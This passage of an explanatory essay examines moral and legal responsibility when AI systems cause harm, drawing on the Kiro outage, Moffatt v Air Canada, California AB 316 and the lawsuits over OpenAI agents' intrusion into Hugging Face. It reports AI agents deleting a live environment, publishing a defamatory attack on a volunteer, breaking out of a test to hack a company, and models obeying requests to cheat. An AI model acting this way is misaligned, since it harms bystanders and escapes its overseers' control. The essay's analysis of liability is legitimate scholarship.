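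| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own decision | The doctor cannot tell the patient why she relied on the result | Train doctors and give them programs they can question |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain itself to citizens | The health ministry cannot justify approving the program | Publish test results and allow outside audits |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is her job | Nobody has the job of testing the program each month | Give a named person that job, and time to do it |

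Matthias wrote mainly about the gap in culpability, which may be the hardest to close after an accident. The gap in active responsibility is easier to close beforehand, and closing it can also close the gap in culpability, because a person who neglects a job she accepted is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to consider people and machines together, so that the whole system responds to human reasons and at least one person understands both what the machine can do and her own responsibility for it.

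Floridi and Sanders had earlier separated two ideas often combined in the word "responsible". In their terms, a machine that is the source of a wrong is "accountable" for it, but is "responsible" only if it deserves blame. People could respond by modifying the machine, disconnecting it or deleting it without keeping a copy, whether or not it felt guilty. Their choice of words is unfortunate, since a company might announce that its system was accountable and say no more. But on their definition, calling a machine accountable does not excuse the people who built it or put it to use.

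### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for a harm, people can unfairly blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame despite having had little control over the automated system, and this protects the system and its makers.

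One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at that height. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft became very slow and started again when they lowered the nose, even though lowering it was correct. Blaming only the pilots ignores much of what made their mistakes likely.

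Awad, Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). People read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. They put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. The cases were short and imaginary, but the reactions suggest that the public may help to create crumple zones without any company encouraging it.

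Elish's idea is a problem for the popular remedy of a "human in the loop". If one person had been told to approve every action in the Hugging Face intrusion, she would have had to judge one every 22 seconds. She would have been officially responsible for the attack but almost powerless to stop it. A company that names a responsible person therefore also has to give her the time, information and authority to intervene.

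### "User error" at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, stopped working. The Financial Times reported the outage the following February, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

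In a rebuttal on its website, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

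These accounts conflict less than they seem to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The access controls explain why the deletion was possible, and the anonymous employees' account explains why it happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But with an ordinary tool, an engineer would have had to choose to delete the environment. If the employees are right, Kiro made that choice, so it fits the definition of a tool badly.

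Amazon said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, so it matters what the engineer saw. If Kiro displayed its plan to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, the engineer had both control and knowledge, and "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro went ahead without asking, and the engineer did not know that it could, the engineer had little control or knowledge. Amazon has the records that could settle this but did not describe them in its statement.

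Other people at Amazon had more control over the conditions. Managers decided which permissions an engineer could pass on to an agent, and that such changes did not need a second person's review. Jacobs reports that the company had set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the outage really was foreseeable, these managers meet both conditions for blame. In that case there is no responsibility gap, but the responsibility lies further up the company than the phrase "user error" suggests.

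The case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. In its statement, Amazon blamed a user, which protected a product it sells to other companies. But it named no engineer and responded by changing its procedures, which suggests it did not think one careless person was the whole problem. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody, "AI or not", should have had that much access without a colleague's review.

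The argument resumed in March, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a crash to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon published another correction on 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools. It again blamed a user's error rather than the AI, but accepted that its own systems had let the error do more damage than they should have.

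Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. That person may have been correcting a mistake or protecting a product, and the document alone does not show which. An investigator would therefore need records of what the software did, as well as the company's description of it.

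### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Amazon could easily identify its engineer, but Scott Shambaugh had no easy way to identify who was behind the AI agent that attacked his reputation in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the software faster. The account belonged to an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

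In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains why he rejected the agent's code. The project requires a person to be involved in any new code, and he had set this task aside as practice for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented details. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his.

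Nobody claimed the agent at first. In a later post, Shambaugh concluded from its public activity that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. Its operator then came forward anonymously, with an account that Shambaugh quotes but nobody can verify. The operator said they had set the agent up to find and fix faults in scientific software, as a kind of social experiment, and that the attack was the agent's own idea. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running for six more days.

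Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed it, this was misuse and the operator is clearly to blame. If the agent acted on its own, this is the kind of case Matthias had in mind, because the agent may have changed its own rules.

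Those rules were in a text file that described the agent's character. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to let humans or AI bully it. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. So the operator may not have written the instructions that made the attack likely. The file also did not tell the agent to harm anyone, and one of its few firm rules was against leaking private information. OpenClaw was only weeks old, so an operator might not have expected an attack of this kind.

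But the operator had chosen not to know, and a person who tells an agent to reply to strangers without asking first is not excused by having left the replies unread. This operator could have read the file, required approval for blog posts or switched the agent off. The operator's blame for the first post depends on how foreseeable it was, but the operator is clearly to blame for letting the agent run for six more days after learning what it had done. Anyone who has read about this case can no longer claim that such an attack is unforeseeable.

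The agent's account later posted a comment defending its operator, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused. An operator can also shut an agent down, and so has more control over it than most bosses have over an employee.

Shambaugh could not find the person responsible, a practical problem that better philosophy would not have solved. The operator had used several AI models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh wants laws that hold operators liable, ways to trace an agent to its owner, and a requirement that websites enforce the rules. Such tracing might also remove the protection of people who publish anonymously for good reasons.

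While Shambaugh was dealing with the agent, the news site Ars Technica published a story about the case that included quotations an AI had made up and attributed to him. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site withdrew the story. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working as it should. Software had produced falsehoods about him in both cases, but readers knew who had published the quotations and whom to complain to.

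### What people do when a machine can take the blame

Calling an AI system a "tool" or an "agent" can affect whom people hold responsible, even when the facts stay the same. Epstein, Levine and colleagues studied this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). In 2018, a portrait made with AI had sold at the auction house Christie's for about $432,000. The sellers, a French art collective, had used code that another programmer had shared, and people argued over who deserved the credit.

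In one study, people who thought of the AI as more humanlike gave it more of the responsibility. Other differences between those people could explain this, so the researchers ran an experiment in which some participants read about an AI system described as a tool and others read about it described as an agent. Participants divided responsibility among the people involved, such as the artist who used the system and the technologist who developed it. Describing the system as an agent reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's.

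If the result carries over from art to software, calling Kiro a tool would direct blame towards the engineer who used it, and calling it an agent would direct blame towards Amazon, which developed it and also employed the engineer. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same account of the outage, calling Kiro a tool for some and an agent for others, and then telling them all whether the engineer had approved the deletion. If the wording still made a difference after that, it would be influencing their judgement more than the facts justify.

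Handing a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the studies used a game in which people report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers, so they can cheat by reporting a six when they rolled a two.

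About 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people had to give a machine exact rules for what to report, about 75 per cent were honest. Others set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out the rest, and more than 84 per cent of them cheated to some degree. A rule such as "if the die shows two, report six" is plainly an instruction to lie. Turning a dial towards profit can have the same result without the person having to put the lie into words.

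The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. Participants did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, most of the people who received them refused, while the models usually complied. Adding a warning against cheating made the models more honest, especially when it explicitly forbade cheating in that task, but it usually did not eliminate the cheating. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models may refuse more often.

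The die game results are a reason not to excuse people simply because they never gave the harmful order. A manager who tells an agent to clear every invoice by Friday, without asking how, has left out the instruction that would have made her hesitate. But a die game with small payments is very different from running a company, and the results do not show that everyone who gives an agent a vague goal wants it to cheat.

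## Can a company say in court that the AI did it?

When someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, a court has to decide who pays, even if philosophers would find nobody to blame. In one small Canadian case, Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. But he had to apply before the flight, so the airline refused him the discount.

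Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* reproduces the passage in which he answered that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

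"Separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, though people often repeat it as the airline's own phrase. The argument itself was even odder, since calling the chatbot a representative should not have helped Air Canada at all. Companies are normally liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless in giving it, that he relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. None of these requirements depends on what kind of thing a chatbot is. Rivers awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this was an easy case because the airline had published the wrong answer on its own website. It is harder to decide who should pay when an agent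 harms a stranger by doing something nobody asked it to do.

### What California forbids

California legislators discussed Moffatt's case when they considered Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI and is sued over harm it allegedly caused may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

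Suppose a decorator forgets to lock a customer's front door, and an arsonist walks in and burns the house down. The decorator can argue that the arsonist, not the unlocked door, caused the fire. A company might try to blame its own AI in the same way, but AB 316 doesn't allow that defense.

The law covers far more than AI companies. Suppose the building firm's payment agent sends a supplier's money to a stranger, and the supplier goes out of business. The supplier could sue the firm that used the agent, the company that developed it, or a consultant who had modified it, and none of them could argue in their defense that the agent acted on its own.

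The statute preserves all other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could try to show that the supplier was already bankrupt. The developer could point out that the firm let the agent pay new accounts without limit. Either could argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

This last argument allows part of the defense that the legislators wanted to exclude. A developer that cannot tell the court, "The agent acted by itself, so we are not liable," can still say, "We tested the agent for six months and it never did anything like this." The second argument is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that learning machines create a responsibility gap. It is also fair, since a developer who tested thoroughly deserves better treatment than one who didn't test at all. Judges will have to distinguish the two arguments, though much of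 the evidence will be the same.

Two opponents of the bill, the industry association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood its purpose but feared that it could stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its June 2025 analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, that defendants could still present such evidence. The version that became law states this explicitly and names the same three subjects.

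Supporters had a different problem. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the argument the bill would ban. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that the state could not wait decades while companies tried out new theories in court. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wanted broader rules on AI liability and acknowledged that this bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases. Both sides therefore expected the law to have a modest effect, since it removes one defense without changing what a plaintiff must prove.

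AB 316 defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works out from its input what outputs to generate, for "explicit or implicit objectives". This comes close to describing an agent. Yet in its analysis, the committee describes people as responsible "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". The definition and the analysis are compatible if "tools" is meant to prescribe who should answer for AI. The word would be a doubtful description of a system with its own objectives and a high degree of autonomy.

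### Carelessness and the law of agency

Most suits over accidents are for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm, so a court can decide a negligence case involving an AI system without asking what the system intended. The court still has to judge how much care is reasonable, which is difficult for a technology with few settled standards.

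A company may argue that it was as careful as the rest of its industry. An American appeals court rejected this defence in 1932, in the case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Two tugs without working radios had missed weather reports that would have kept them in port, and they lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise reject the defence if an AI company left its monitoring software off during a dangerous test and argued that its competitors did the same.

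Agency law applies less naturally to AI. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, requires both to be persons. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Agency law therefore treats an "AI agent" as something like a tool rather than as an agent.

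Classifying an AI agent as an instrument can help the victim. An employer must usually pay for harm an employee does in the course of her work, but not for harm she does on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while on her round, her employer pays. If she hits one after taking the van to the seaside for the weekend without permission, it may not have to. If an AI agent counted as an employee, the company using it could argue that the agent had gone on such a frolic. OpenAI's agents broke into another company although their instructions ruled out every method except exploiting the known flaw, so OpenAI could plausibly make that argument. A company cannot make it about an instrument, because an instrument does not act on its own.

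In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argued that the law should rely on objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for a state of mind in the machine. In a negligence suit, this approach avoids an argument about machine minds. It is less useful in a criminal court, where the prosecution usually has to prove what somebody knew or intended.

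### Was the attack on Hugging Face a crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, to do so with intent to defraud, or to knowingly send code and damage a computer on purpose. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert written three weeks before OpenAI published its full account, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) considered whether OpenAI could be liable under this law. They noted that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system, rather than a person, breaks in.

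A company usually commits a crime through the people who work for it. If an OpenAI engineer had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, her intention could count as the company's. But no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted this, and the company had meant the agents to have no internet access. Many of the agents wrote that the attack went beyond what they were authorised to do. The same statement from an employee would be damning, but no court has treated a program's text as a company's knowledge.

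Cohen and colleagues think recklessness may offer a way around this problem. One part of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and an indirect route to the internet. That may well be true, but the recklessness in this offence concerns the damage. The access must still be intentional, so running a reckless test is not enough by itself.

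The oldest precedent involves a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released in November 1988. He designed it to expose security weaknesses by copying itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread without slowing the machines down, so he had it check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report that they had one, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same machine. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

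Morris argued on appeal that he had never meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court upheld his conviction, holding that the law at the time required the government to prove only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, not that he intended the resulting harm. His intent to gain access was clear because he had designed the program to guess passwords and get into machines where he had no account.

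Cohen and colleagues cite Morris's case as support for holding a company liable when its program acts without further direction. The case does support liability for the damage, but its support is limited because Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside its own. Their other precedent, from 2021, has the same limit. A court allowed a claim that a software update from Porsche had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

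President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, does not fill this gap. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. It targets misuse, so it fits a fraudster who sends an agent to steal passwords much better than a company whose agents escape from a test.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to switch off a safeguard, the risks they considered and who approved it. They work for Ballard Spahr, a law firm that advises companies on such cases, and they present the record as a possible defence against a charge of recklessness. The advice could also improve safety by putting a named person in charge. But a record that correctly predicted an escape could become the prosecution's best evidence if the company ran the test anyway.

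### The suits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco, the first suit over the intrusion to rely on a hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on AB 316 and on California's own computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The word "causes" makes this law a better fit than the federal one, because a person can cause access without breaking in personally. But the plaintiff still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

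*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". To accept the first allegation, the court would have to treat a program as something that can know. The second is more conventional. American courts generally find wilful blindness when a person believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's staff had traced a security alert to the test in June and let the test continue. That helps LASST, though staff who misjudged the danger could have done the same.

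AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but it does not establish that OpenAI's staff knew about the access, and OpenAI can still deny that they did. The statute also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST is not a victim of the hack. Lotz reports that LASST claims responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought somebody should. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

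That week, Florida's attorney general instead asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party had approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* largely avoids the question of who intended the attack. Its two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing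 outweighs its value to society.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His complaint also describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable systems that often act deceptively and destructively to complete their tasks. These claims are compatible, because the more often a company has seen its systems behave like determined agents, the harder it is to claim that it could not have expected an attack, even if it could not have predicted this one.

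The same reasoning makes OpenAI's public statements risky. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a remark about dangerous actions "that no human directed", which OpenAI meant as a warning, not a legal defence. Bonta cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. Punishing honest warnings would give companies a reason to keep quiet, so judges would do better to weigh what a company did about a danger than how often it mentioned it.

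Bonta speaks of "80 known incidents", and the complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That reply is relevant to whether the state is being fair, but as the tugboat owners learned, it is a weak answer to whether the company took enough care.

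Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that federal regulators and a group of 15 state attorneys general were also seeking information about AI incidents. The suits by LASST, Florida and California are all civil. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on California's claims.

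### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has made it easier for some victims to win without proving that anyone was careless. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the developer as its manufacturer. Someone injured by a product has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

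Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and judges must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. This is the opposite of Matthias's position on machines that keep learning, such as the hospital program that missed a tumour. A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software the manufacturer still controlled.

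Victims also get help with proof. If a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to show why the program failed, a judge can presume the defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, or avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this second defence, but where they keep it, a small part of the gap that Matthias described remains.

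Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data used only for work, or for a purely financial loss. Hugging Face and the building firm that lost £240,000 could not have used the directive. Nor could Moffatt, since the chatbot's mistake cost him only money.

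A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that do require proof of fault. If a victim could show that a company had breached a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what its AI system did, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. Victims could also have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Claims that require proof of fault therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

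### Laws against AI persons

Rivers thought it remarkable to treat a chatbot as a separate legal entity, but legislators could create such an entity. A company is already a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although it has no mind apart from the people who run it. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it.

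These laws do not settle whether AI is a tool. Both also deny legal personhood to animals, yet a wolf hunting a deer is an agent by most philosophers' tests. Utah's law also excludes plants and bodies of water, partly in response to campaigners who want legal rights for nature. Legislators grant legal personhood for practical purposes, so having or lacking it does not show whether something is an agent.

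The practical reason not to make an AI system a legal person is that it could then be the only defendant in a suit, and if it owned nothing, the victim would get no money. The California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that personhood could let companies that profited from AI escape liability for the harm it does.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further. According to Realnoe Vremya's *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью*, it would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property, hold bank accounts or run companies. It would also make the person who owns or developed a system responsible for any harm it does. The rule about harm doesn't need the declaration about sentience, since it would work just as well if the systems were conscious.

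Even if the law denies AI personhood, an operator could avoid liability by setting up an ordinary company with almost no money to own the agent. A victim could sue the company, win and still collect nothing. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would protect victims better than any statement about what AI is.

### Does the law need AI to be a tool?

Most of these rules work the same way whether AI is a tool, an agent or an extension of human reason. AB 316 treats AI systems as possibly autonomous but doesn't let defendants use that as an excuse. For European product law to apply, a company only has to sell the system, whether it is a tool or an agent. Even if a court decided that a language model chooses its own goals, a patient whose tumour was missed would have to prove the same things as before.

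The question matters much more where a law depends on what someone knew or intended. If only people can know or intend things, a break-in that no person intended or knew about may not be a crime under the hacking laws, however much damage it does. If an agent's knowledge counts as its owner's, a company could be guilty of a crime that nobody on its staff suspected. Neither result is attractive, and a judge may have to choose between them when ruling on LASST's claim that the agents acted "knowingly".

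Legislators could spare judges that choice by creating an offence of failing to control a dangerous system. Similarly, under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can be guilty of an offence without having wanted it to attack, and the prosecution does not have to prove what the dog intended.
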